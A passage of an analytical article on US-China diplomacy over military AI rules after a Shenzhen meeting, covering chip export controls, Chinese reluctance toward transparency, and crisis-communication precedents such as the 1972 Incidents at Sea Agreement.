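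The Trump administration also worries that rules would slow American companies. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan notes, and Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Bessent also says the Shenzhen understanding has "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reports. That claim is easier to maintain while the understanding has no details. If it required officers to approve each step of targeting, it would slow a process that Hegseth wants to speed up, and so greatly affect competition.

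Beijing's complaints start with American export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. On the day of the new restrictions, Mao was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. From Beijing's point of view, Washington wants both to hold back China's AI and to reassure China about American AI.

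Transparency is also riskier for China, which has the smaller arsenal and relies more on secrecy. A Chinese general may see questions about command software as reconnaissance. Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse inspections, but this concern doesn't apply to rules about how close two drone boats may come to each other.

Chinese officials also object more broadly to crisis communications. They argue that safety arrangements make it less risky for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, and that the safest course would be for them to leave. The argument has some force, because a government that fears accidents less may take more chances. But Soviet admirals could have said the same about American patrols in the Black Sea, and they signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement because their own captains were also involved in collisions at sea.
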